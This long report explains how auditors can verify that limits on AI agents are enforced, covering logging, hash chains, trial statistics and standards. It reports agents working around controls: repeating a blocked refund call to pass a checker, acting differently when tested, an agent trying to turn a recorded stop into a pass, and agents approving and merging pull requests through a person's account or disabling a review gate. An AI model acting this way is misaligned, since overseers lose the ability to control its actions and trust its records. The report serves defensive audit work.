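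Researchers have also built tools that inject faults into agents, mostly to test how well the agents cope or whether someone can diagnose the fault. *AgentCheck* (2026) sits between an agent and its tools and alters the tools' responses in 12 ways. The program in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can delay a model's response or a message between agents. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) includes a fault that makes an agent repeat the same tool call, and it records every injected fault separately from the agent's own logs. An auditor could use these tools to provoke retries and timeouts, but would have to add a check that the limit still held.

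*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) calls the tools for testing agents immature, and an auditor who wants to know whether a step cap covers subagents will probably have to write that test. It needn't take much code. The scripted model Joshi used to assess Crewroom was about 170 lines long and could also return refusals, errors and malformed output.

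## What the records and the number of trials can prove

The auditor's scripts show how the shop's harness behaves on the day of the test. The payment processor may also want to know whether the agent issued any refunds in the previous six months, and that answer has to come from records. If a limit depends on the model following instructions, results can vary between runs, so the number of runs checked also matters.

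### What a log has to hold

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an auditor needs in order to judge an agent's past actions. The record must contain the actions, their context, enough detail to check the actions against the rules, and the chain of people and agents responsible. It also needs protection against alteration.

An auditor checking a log against a rule may find that the run complied, that it broke the rule, or that the log lacks the information needed to decide. Nian and colleagues prove that one missing field can make a rule undecidable for every run, however many events the log contains. Suppose a shop allows its agent to give refunds of up to $20, but the log leaves out the amounts. The auditor then can't tell whether the agent kept to the limit, even with a million entries.

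For the shop's two limits, the log needs the following.

| Entry | What the auditor can't determine without it |
|---|---|
| The call that the model proposed, with its arguments | Whether the model tried to break the limit |
| The decision, and the rule behind it | Whether the limit blocked the call or something else did |
| The call that the harness executed | Whether an approved call ran, and with the same arguments |
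| The effect, such as the payment service's transaction number | Whether any money moved |
| The version of the rules in force | Which limit applied that day |
| The ticket, and the parent of each subagent | Whether all the agents on a ticket stayed within 20 model calls together |

The step limit also requires an entry for every model call, because a list of tool calls doesn't show how many there were.

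The log should also record blocked attempts. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the procedure or bypassed it.

The decision and the execution need separate entries because an approved call may never run. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested Oathpost, which saves each decision in a database before sending it to the agent's program. Shaw sent 155,946 requests over 70 runs, and in most runs crashed, froze or cut off some part of the system. Every decision that reached the program was in the database, but so were 287 decisions on requests that never got an answer. Another 4,548 answers arrived after the program's two-second deadline, when it would already have refused the call or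 gone ahead without an answer, depending on its settings.

The shop should also keep its logs for a long time. Anthropic found one of its January incidents only in August, by which time a company that deletes its logs after six months would have lost the January records.

### Deciding in advance what would settle a claim

Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a claim must state its policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records. The auditor and the company should also agree on how to reach a verdict before anyone reads the records.

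The shop's letter stated that the agent cannot issue refunds. Records show only what happened, so they can't prove this. They could settle the narrower claim that, according to the payment service's list of transactions, nobody used the agent's payment key to make a refund between 1 January and 30 June.

One refund on that list would contradict the claim, even if most of the shop's own log were missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the list would have included every such refund. If part of the list is missing and the rest shows no refund, the verdict is "undecidable", and Zhao recommends that the auditor name the missing record. Reporting a violation would be wrong, because a gap in the records doesn't show that the agent did anything.

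### How to detect a changed log

An agent with a shell may be able to edit or delete a log file on its own machine, perhaps while clearing disk space. The harness should therefore send its log entries to a separate system, using an account that the agent's tools can't access.

A common way to reveal later changes is a hash chain. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same one. If *eᵢ* is the *i*-th entry in the log and ‖ means joining two texts, its hash is

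*hᵢ* = SHA-256(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *eᵢ*).

Each entry's hash depends on the previous entry's hash, so if someone changes entry 40, its hash and all later ones no longer match. Numbering the entries also shows when one is missing from the middle.

Someone who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' tool calls on another machine, addresses this by copying the latest hash to a separate store that only accepts additions. If the shop also runs that store, the payment processor still has to trust the shop. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about append-only logs in general. Signing an old log doesn't help either, because the signature can't show whether anyone changed the log before it was signed.

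A chain that has lost its newest entries still passes the check, because all the remaining links are intact. Shaw demonstrated this by letting the database confirm each entry before it was safely on disk, then crashing it. Over five runs, the database lost seven decisions that the agent's program had already received, and every chain still passed the check.

A hash chain also cannot reveal an entry that the harness never wrote. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered a coding harness so that it falsified its own log. The harness omitted one of the model's replies in 14 runs and added a fabricated sentence in another 14, and the hash chain passed verification in all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident logging system, expressly excludes completeness from its goals.

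Harness logs can also be incomplete when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejects some model replies, such as those with several tool calls, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Its logs were missing tool calls in 19 of the 28 runs that Dai and colleagues made with GPT-5.5. An auditor who used those logs to count model calls would count too few and might conclude that the agent had stayed within its limit.

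### A second record

Reading a log closely is a poor way to find such gaps. When Dai and colleagues made one careful change to each of 115 logs, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the originals. Three people read each log, and a majority flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

Comparing the log with the researchers' own record of what passed between the harness, the model and the environment worked much better. On the GPT-5.5 runs, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Thirteen keep no comparable record, and three keep only a log that the framework writes.

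Zhao's proof shows why a second record matters. Two versions of a month could be identical except that in one, the agent made a forbidden refund and left it out of its log. The logs would then be the same, so an auditor who read nothing else couldn't conclude that the limit held.

The shop already has access to two suitable records. The payment service lists every transaction, and the model provider probably keeps a record of usage. The auditor should compare each record with the shop's log and look for entries missing from either one. A refund that appears only on the payment service's list may have bypassed the harness, or the harness may have failed to log it. The agent needs its own payment key, since a refund made with a shared key could have been made by a colleague. Neither record would show store credit, which is another reason to settle whether store credit counts as a refund.

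Good logging needn't slow the agent down much. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a program that checks tool calls before they run and records its decisions in a signed hash chain. It can't record calls that bypass it. The program added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. On one laptop, Oathpost sustained about 58 decisions per second for a single customer. A shop with 10,000 tickets a day and 20 tool calls per ticket would average just over two tool calls per second.

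The shop also has to choose what happens when the log is unavailable. By default, Oathpost runs the call anyway and leaves a marker showing that no decision exists. That may be acceptable for looking up an order but not for making a payment.

### Checking the order of an agent's actions

With a reliable log, a program can check whole runs automatically. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, present a language for rules about which tools an agent calls, how often and in what order. It is a form of temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences. One of their examples is

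G(search → F cite).

In the rule G(search → F cite), G means "at every point in the run" and F means "now or at some later point", so every search must eventually be followed by a citation. The run search, cite, search breaks the rule because no citation follows the second search. Software can't enforce this rule by blocking calls, because a citation could still come at any time before the run ends. AgentLTL checks such rules after the run, and checks others, such as a ban on `issue_refund`, before each call runs.

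Rules in this notation can contain errors that are easy to miss. To require a look-up before any refund, the shop might write Before(read_order, issue_refund). AgentLTL defines Before as false if either tool is not called, so every run without a refund would count as a violation. Before also compares only the first call to each tool, so looking up one order would permit refunds on all the others.

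The published rule may be less strict than it looks. AgentLTL formally defines Called as true if the tool appears anywhere in the run. If "search" and "cite" are abbreviations for Called, an agent that cites before searching would pass. An auditor should therefore test the checker on logs that clearly break the rule.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of artificial procedure with arithmetic tools. They scored each run from 0 to 1 by the weighted share of rules it satisfied. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that an agent followed the procedure.

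Blocking a forbidden call and warning the model raised the average score for five of the seven models (from 0.60 to 0.87 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example) and slightly lowered it for the other two. A stricter setting, which ended the run after repeated violations, gave the lowest score for three models according to the results table, although the text reports four. An average score can't show whether a limit held, because a run could score 0.95 and still include a forbidden refund.

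AgentLTL lets the author of a rule choose among four severity levels.

| Level | What AgentLTL does with a forbidden call |
|---|---|
| `HARD_STOP` | Blocks it and ends the run |
| `SOFT_BLOCK` | Blocks it and lets the agent try something else, but ends the run after a set number of blocked attempts |
| `BLOCK_AND_WARN` | Blocks it with a warning, but runs it if the model's very next call is identical |
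| `TOLERATE` | Logs a warning and runs it |

At `BLOCK_AND_WARN`, the model can issue a forbidden refund by requesting it twice, because AgentLTL treats the second request as a deliberate override. The models in the experiment rarely repeated a blocked call, but nothing in the software stops them from doing so. An auditor whose script requests the refund only once would see it blocked and might wrongly record the limit as enforced. The script should send exactly the same request twice in a row.

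### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a limit exists only in the prompt and the agent has handled *n* test tickets without breaking it. If the true violation rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If the true rate were above the bound, a clean result would occur less than one time in 20. The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate of the true rate, which may well be zero. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the formal version of this result. For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proves the general version, which also covers tests with some failures.

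| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Violations a day at that rate, with 10,000 tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% | 1,810 |
| 200 | 1.49% | 149 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 1 |

Finding no violations in 200 tickets is still compatible with up to 149 violations a day. Even if one of Dhuri's groups of 15 runs had no violations, a violation rate of 18% would still be possible.

The last column assumes that the test tickets resemble the shop's ordinary ones. If all 200 test tickets asked for a refund, the bound applies only to refund requests. If one ticket in 50 is a refund request, the shop gets 200 of them a day, and the bound is about three violations a day. Testing the tickets most likely to cause trouble therefore gives a much lower bound from the same number of tests, provided that the shop knows how common those tickets are and that the others carry almost no risk.

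The same method shows how uncertain the shop's earlier result was. The shop found three violations in 300 tickets that asked for a refund, so the upper bound on the violation rate is about 2.6%. Over 50,000 ordinary tickets, the shop can't rule out 26 improper refunds instead of the expected 10.

Rare violations are especially hard to test for. Kaur calculates that 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a violation rate of 1%, but that even 520 clean trials barely help distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. The chance that all 520 would be clean is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one. By contrast, a single violation that the auditor can reproduce proves that the agent can break the limit.

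### When the formula gives too low a bound

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent real use, and that the system stays the same afterwards. Repeating a ticket doesn't produce independent trials. Suppose the auditor runs 10 tickets 20 times each, and the wording of a ticket almost entirely determines what the model does. The 200 runs then amount to about 10 independent trials, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1.49%.

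Shaw points out the same problem in the Oathpost experiment. If its 125,112 decisions were independent trials, the bound would be 0.0024%. But records are most likely to disappear in the fraction of a second around a crash, and Shaw caused most kinds of fault only five times. With five trials, the bound for each of those kinds of fault is 45%.

A test on ordinary tickets is also unrepresentative if customers word their tickets to get a refund, because its results put no upper limit on how often such wording succeeds. Adversarial tests such as Uppala's are unrepresentative in the opposite direction, because they tempt the model more strongly than ordinary work does.

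If a model obeys its limits whenever it thinks it is being tested, 200 clean trials show only how it behaves when it thinks so, and running more won't reveal what it does otherwise. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves a similar result for an attacker who does nothing until a system has passed its assessment. No finite test can rule out such an attacker, because the assessor sees the same behaviour with or without one. In simulated banking tasks, switching on the attack after approval caused about two additional security violations for every four tasks.

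Monitoring after approval can reduce violations. In one of Singh's experiments, a monitor that could permanently withdraw approval cut them from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, though the agent also carried out fewer tasks.

Real tickets avoid some of these problems because they are representative by definition and contain no test for the model to recognise. Once the agent's payment key has no refund rights, the shop can let the model's refund requests fail and count them in the log. At 10,000 tickets a day, the shop would have 29,956 trials within three days. The rate matters less for refunds once the key prevents them, but the shop can use the same method to count violations of other limits that appear in the log.

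### Where one trial is enough

The formula doesn't apply to deterministic code, which does the same thing every time it starts from the same state and receives the same input. If the harness ends a scripted run after 20 model calls, another 199 runs would add almost no evidence. One trial is enough to test that path through the code, as in Uppala's test with hidden tools.

The remaining doubt is about untested paths. Joshi's recorded scenarios for Crewroom reached only about a quarter of the places where its main function leaves or restarts a loop, and repeating them a thousand times would not have reached the rest. For enforced limits, an auditor should therefore report which paths the tests covered, such as retries, subagents and resumed sessions, as well as how many tests passed.

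Enforcement has a big practical advantage because it takes far fewer trials to verify than a prompt does. The shop needs almost 30,000 trials without an improper refund to show that a prompt keeps the rate below one in 10,000 tickets, under assumptions that may not hold. It can show that a payment key can't make refunds by sending one valid refund request and confirming that the payment service refuses it because of the key's permissions. The shop also needs to check that the agent can't reach any other key.

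Faults that depend on timing are an exception, because whether a single trial catches one is partly luck. In Shaw's experiment, the decisions that Oathpost lost had all reached the program between 2 milliseconds before and 75 milliseconds after the command to crash the database.

### What has to be tested again

A test result applies only to the system that the auditor tested. If the shop has 150 clean trials with its old model and 50 with a new one, it can't add them together. The upper bound for the new model is 5.8%, based on its own 50 trials, not the 1.49% that 200 trials would give.

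| Change | What the shop should repeat |
|---|---|
| The model | All live-model trials, starting again from zero |
| The system prompt, a rules file or a tool's description | All live-model trials that depend on the text |
| A new tool or a new credential | Scripted tests of every route to the forbidden effect, and live-model trials if the model can see the change |
| The framework, the harness or its settings | All scripted tests, and live-model trials if the model now receives different text |
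| The logging | A check that a known call appears in the log with every field |

Changing only the model doesn't invalidate the scripted tests, because they don't use the model. But the new model may behave in ways the scripts don't cover. For example, if it requests several tools in one turn and the old model never did, the auditor needs a script for that.

Even small updates count as changes. One update to Claude Code, for example, exempted more servers from an organisation's list. A model provider may also update a model without changing its name, so the shop should ask for a fixed version if one is available.

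Zhao recommends recording the versions of the model, tool definitions and controls with each run, and comparing them with the versions that should be in force. The shop can have a program compare the recorded versions with those the auditor tested and report the first run that doesn't match.

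## Who checks these limits and against what criteria

The auditor in the shop example could read all the code, choose the tests and run them with the real payment key. The payment processor has none of that access and relies on someone else's audit, so it needs to know which criteria the auditor used and what the shop let the auditor see.

### What the published criteria ask for

The most detailed criteria come from OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes guidance on software security. Its best-known AI document lists the ten biggest risks in applications built on language models. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, reports that "excessive agency" rose from sixth to third place in the 2026 list. The term covers agents with more tools, permissions or independence than their work needs. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced the list in September along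 with a new Agent Control Standard. The list ranks risks to raise awareness, and an auditor can't use it to pass or fail a system.

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* provides criteria for checking these limits. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements at three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, level 2 for production and customer-facing systems, and level 3 for critical infrastructure and other high-value targets. OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most production systems.

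The wording below comes from *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, a draft of the chapter on agents from before version 1.0.

| Subject | Operative words | Level | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets for a run | "configured and enforced by the orchestration runtime" | 1 | A technical control |
| Budgets across subagents | Counters "tracked per request chain" that stop the whole chain | 2 | A technical control |
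| Runaway loops | "security testing covers runaway loops" | 3 | A test |
| Tool permissions | Enforced policies on "which tools an agent may invoke" and with which values | 1 | A technical control |
| Access decisions | "never by the AI model itself" | 2 | A technical control |
| Logs | "tamper-evident", with the decision, tool parameters and outcome | 2 | A technical control |

A written policy satisfies none of these. The shop's original refund ban would have failed at level 1 because it existed only in the prompt. The shop's first step counter would have failed at level 2 because it missed the subagents. The draft states that a token cap at a gateway is not enough by itself, so a gateway counter like LiteLLM's would not suffice alone.

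The draft has two gaps, however. Its budgets cover recursion depth, parallel work, time, tokens and money, but not turns or tool calls, so a company could meet the requirement with a token cap and still not enforce its promise of "at most 20 steps". The second gap is in testing. Every requirement begins with "Verify that", but the one that explicitly calls for testing runaway loops is at level 3. A company that aims for level 2, as OWASP recommends, might never run a script that keeps looping to see whether the limit stops it. OWASP's research wiki suggests audit steps for each requirement, which a careful assessor could use to fill the second gap.

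Auditors should also cite the version with the requirement number. In the draft, C9.4.3 covers tamper-evident logs, but in version 1.0 it covers rotating agents' credentials. Beard confirms in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that the final version of the chapter still covers execution budgets, loop control, tool isolation and runtime authorisation.

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents. Its requirement D003 is "Restrict Unsafe Tool Calls", according to Aguardic, a vendor whose product helps companies meet it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a certification process that includes tests for unsafe tool calls under adversarial conditions, so certification involves both a control and a test of it. Whether a refund counts as "unsafe" presumably depends on what the company has prohibited.

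SOC 2 has no criterion for step limits, but its change-management criterion, CC8.1, calls for a company to authorise, test and approve changes, which should include any change to a step limit.

The EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems can log events automatically (Article 12) and that a person can intervene or halt them with a "stop" button or something similar (Article 14). It also requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). None of these articles sets a step limit or mentions an agent's list of tools. A stop button needs testing, since Khan found frameworks in which actions went ahead after a cancellation.

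The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so a company should check which date now applies to its system. An online shop's support agent is probably not high-risk.

NIST, the US standards agency, has long had general security controls on access, least privilege and audit logs, which an auditor can apply to an agent's accounts like any other account. In February 2026, NIST launched an initiative on standards for agents that covers identity, authorisation, monitoring and interoperability, as *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* notes. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on agents' identity and authorisation. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate under it is not evidence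 that a particular limit works.

### What each auditor can see

What an auditor can see also depends on when they look. Nian and colleagues point out that before deployment, an auditor can inspect code and configuration but not what the agent will do. During a run, the auditor can watch and block live actions, but only those that pass through the software they are monitoring. Afterwards, they can collect the surviving records but can't recreate any that weren't kept.

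The kind of access matters just as much.

| The auditor has | What this allows | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent, as customers use it | Asking for refunds and seeing whether any arrive | Telling a software block from an obedient model |
| Prompts and settings | Listing the limits and the settings meant to enforce them | Caps that the code sets or overrides |
| A test copy whose model and rules they can change | Scripted-model tests, with the rule on and off | Routes that no script happens to try |
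| The code | Finding uncapped loops and ways around a check | Which version ran last month |
| Live logs and the payment service's records | Checking past runs | Anything that nobody recorded |

An internal auditor can usually get all of this, but works for the company making the claim. An auditor hired by a customer sees what the contract allows, which may be the settings and a demonstration. An independent auditor working on a SOC 2 report sees what falls within the agreed scope. At METR, that scope excluded the server that held the stolen key.

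Without the code, an auditor can't trace every path from the model's output to a refund, and has to rely on the developer's account of which component enforces a limit, at least until they have tested it. But they may not need the code for scripted tests like Joshi's, which left the harness untouched. If the shop won't let an outside auditor run these tests, it can run them itself while the auditor watches and reads the results from the payment service.

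An auditor who can only use the finished agent can't tell whether a limit is enforced or only written in the instructions, no matter how many tickets the agent handles without breaking the limit.

The payment processor, though, may be better placed to check the refund ban than any auditor the shop could hire, because it can look up in its own system whether the agent's key has refund rights. It would still need the shop's help to find out whether the agent can access a different key.

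Attestation may eventually reduce the need for trust. *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and TII have developed a standard for verifiable evidence from running agents. Attestation generally means that a trusted component signs a statement of which software is running. Such a statement could show the processor that the shop still runs the version an auditor tested, but not that this version enforces the cap, so somebody would still have to test that once.

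### Evaluators inside the model developers

Two model developers have recently given outside evaluators unusually close access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

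OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

An agreed scope could include the limits on a developer's own internal agents. Anthropic has reported Claude working around restrictions, which is a reason to test those limits. But the shop's step counter and payment key are in the shop's own systems. A favourable report from inside Anthropic or OpenAI might give the shop more confidence in the model without showing whether the shop's limits hold.

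### What companies do in practice

Many companies have relaxed human approval faster than they have improved their records. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. In the same survey, 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

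The survey answers are self-reported, and nobody checked them against the respondents' logs. The commentary in the article comes from an executive at Illumio, a security vendor that benefits when companies worry about this. The 70% doesn't mean that these companies' agents work without limits, since a company can drop an approval step and enforce a cap instead. The drop from 84% to 49% is more informative because it comes from the same survey and depends only on how specific the question was. An auditor who asks "Do you monitor your agents?" will probably get an answer that overstates the monitoring recorded in the logs.

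Respondents also had to name their two main controls for AI. About a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, the least common answer, although most agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. Guardrails built into the AI itself ranked near the top.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* looked for permission limits in 6,145 agent configuration files from a study of 10,008 public GitHub repositories. Fewer than 1% of the files declared any, compared with 33% of the workflow files that automate building and testing software. The paper calls this result only indicative, because the program that read the files was fragile and the finding is based on 31 true positives. It proposes its author's own tool as a remedy.

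The comparison is also weak because some of these file formats have no syntax for tool permissions, so a developer who wanted to restrict tools would have to do it somewhere else. For example, an empty rules file doesn't mean that Codex is running without its sandbox. The more reliable finding is that 10.1% of the tracked files were exact copies of files in unrelated repositories. If the original file states a limit without enforcing it, every project that copies the file starts with the same problem.

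Some teams leave the checking to the agent itself. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied a coding workflow in which almost every control was an instruction. After each block of work, the main agent compared the project's files with an earlier inventory. It was supposed to stop if it found a change that no task had declared. It reported such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped in only four of those, and it once tried to change a recorded stop to a pass.

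Most of the 11 were harmless. Six came from software that synchronises files with the cloud, and several of the others came from Abdo and Brom's own requests. The two were studying their own projects, with an AI agent doing the analysis, so the counts should be read with some caution. But the agent was deciding whether a rule applied to itself, and it mostly decided to continue. Abdo and Brom also cite a study by Dhruv and colleagues in which loops exceeded limits that were set only in the prompt, with one reaching 67 iterations against a limit of 30. Another workflow in that study enforced its loop limits in code.

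### A review gate that agents could pass

In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) describes a subtler problem, in which software enforced a rule every time but the records still couldn't prove what the rule was meant to prove. Manji is the technical lead at Bashi AI, a London start-up that builds credit-analysis software and was preparing for a SOC 2 audit.

Programmers at Bashi propose each change as a pull request, and merging it adds the change to the main version of the product. As evidence for its auditor, the company required each pull request to have a passing automated test and an approval from an account other than the author's. GitHub enforced both conditions without interruption from 3 October 2026. By mid-October there had been 263 merges into the main version, excluding those by a bot that updates software packages. Manji rechecked them all from GitHub's records, and each met both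 conditions for the exact version merged.

But in 71 of them (27%), an AI agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. The agents had no accounts of their own and used people's logins. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried markers of an agent's involvement. GitHub's records show one person proposing a change and another approving it.

In some of those 71 cases, Manji had made the decision and an agent passed it on. In others, Manji left the decision to the agent. Neither Manji nor GitHub recorded which was which. The other 192 merges can't be counted as purely human review either, because one of the two engineers whose accounts approved them had agents read the changes and draft the reviews, then checked the findings before approving.

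In an auditor's terms, the gate operated effectively, but it was designed on the assumption that an account represents a person. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product. Manji expects a SOC 2 auditor to treat their approvals as the technical lead's own, though no auditor has yet tested this.

An outsider with read access could repeat Manji's check of the gate with about a thousand requests to GitHub. But they couldn't have found out who submitted the approvals, because that information was in transcripts on Manji's computer, and Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days. Even Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines.

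The agents' credentials also let them change the gate. On 29 September, before the period of continuous enforcement, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. Over the next two days, scripts temporarily switched enforcement off for other merges under a recorded emergency change. An auditor who inspected the settings before or after one of these merges would have seen the rule in place. Manji found the exceptions by checking each merge and matching it against the commands in the transcripts.

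Written instructions were not enough to enforce the limits. In August, an agent merged two pull requests despite explicit orders to report and take no action. The company later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents. Software fully enforced three of them and partly enforced seven, while the other 35 existed only as text.

The study covers one company with a three-person engineering team, where the agents used the author's own account. It can't show how common the problem is, but any company whose agents share people's logins could have it too. Manji recommends giving agents their own identities, counting approvals only from named people and letting only people change the gate. The AISVS draft similarly requires, at level 1, that each agent have its own identity and not reuse a user's credentials.

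### Whether certification rewards documents

Beard argues that "governance documentation alone does not prove that AI controls work". A board can approve an AI policy and a procurement team can collect suppliers' assurances without anyone trying a forbidden tool call. Beard works for LRQA, which sells security testing and so has a commercial interest in this argument. But AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes the same failure in its guidance, warning of tool registries "maintained as static documents rather than as enforced controls", which leave agents free to use tools nobody has reviewed.

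OWASP leaves governance to ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's risk framework and guides to the EU AI Act, and offers AISVS as a set of testable technical controls to which such frameworks can refer. This is a fair division, because management standards weren't meant to test a step counter, and somebody has to decide whether an agent may issue refunds before anyone can test the ban. But a company shouldn't present a certificate for its management system as proof that its agent can't take a certain action.

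AIUC-1 comes closer to meeting the complaint because it includes technical tests. However, arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in a catalogue of quality standards, notes that a single small company runs the initiative. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, that company helps customers fix their gaps and then runs the technical tests, and a certification audit follows. Accountants treat reviewing one's own work as a threat to independence. The final audit may reduce that threat, depending on who performs it and whether they repeat any of the tests.

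The gate passed its test 263 times out of 263, so more testing alone wouldn't have exposed Bashi's problem. The auditor would also have had to ask whether an agent could submit an approval. Likewise, the payment processor should ask the shop for a certificate along with the exact claim the auditor tested, the routes the auditor tried, and what happened when the same refund request ran with the rule switched off.
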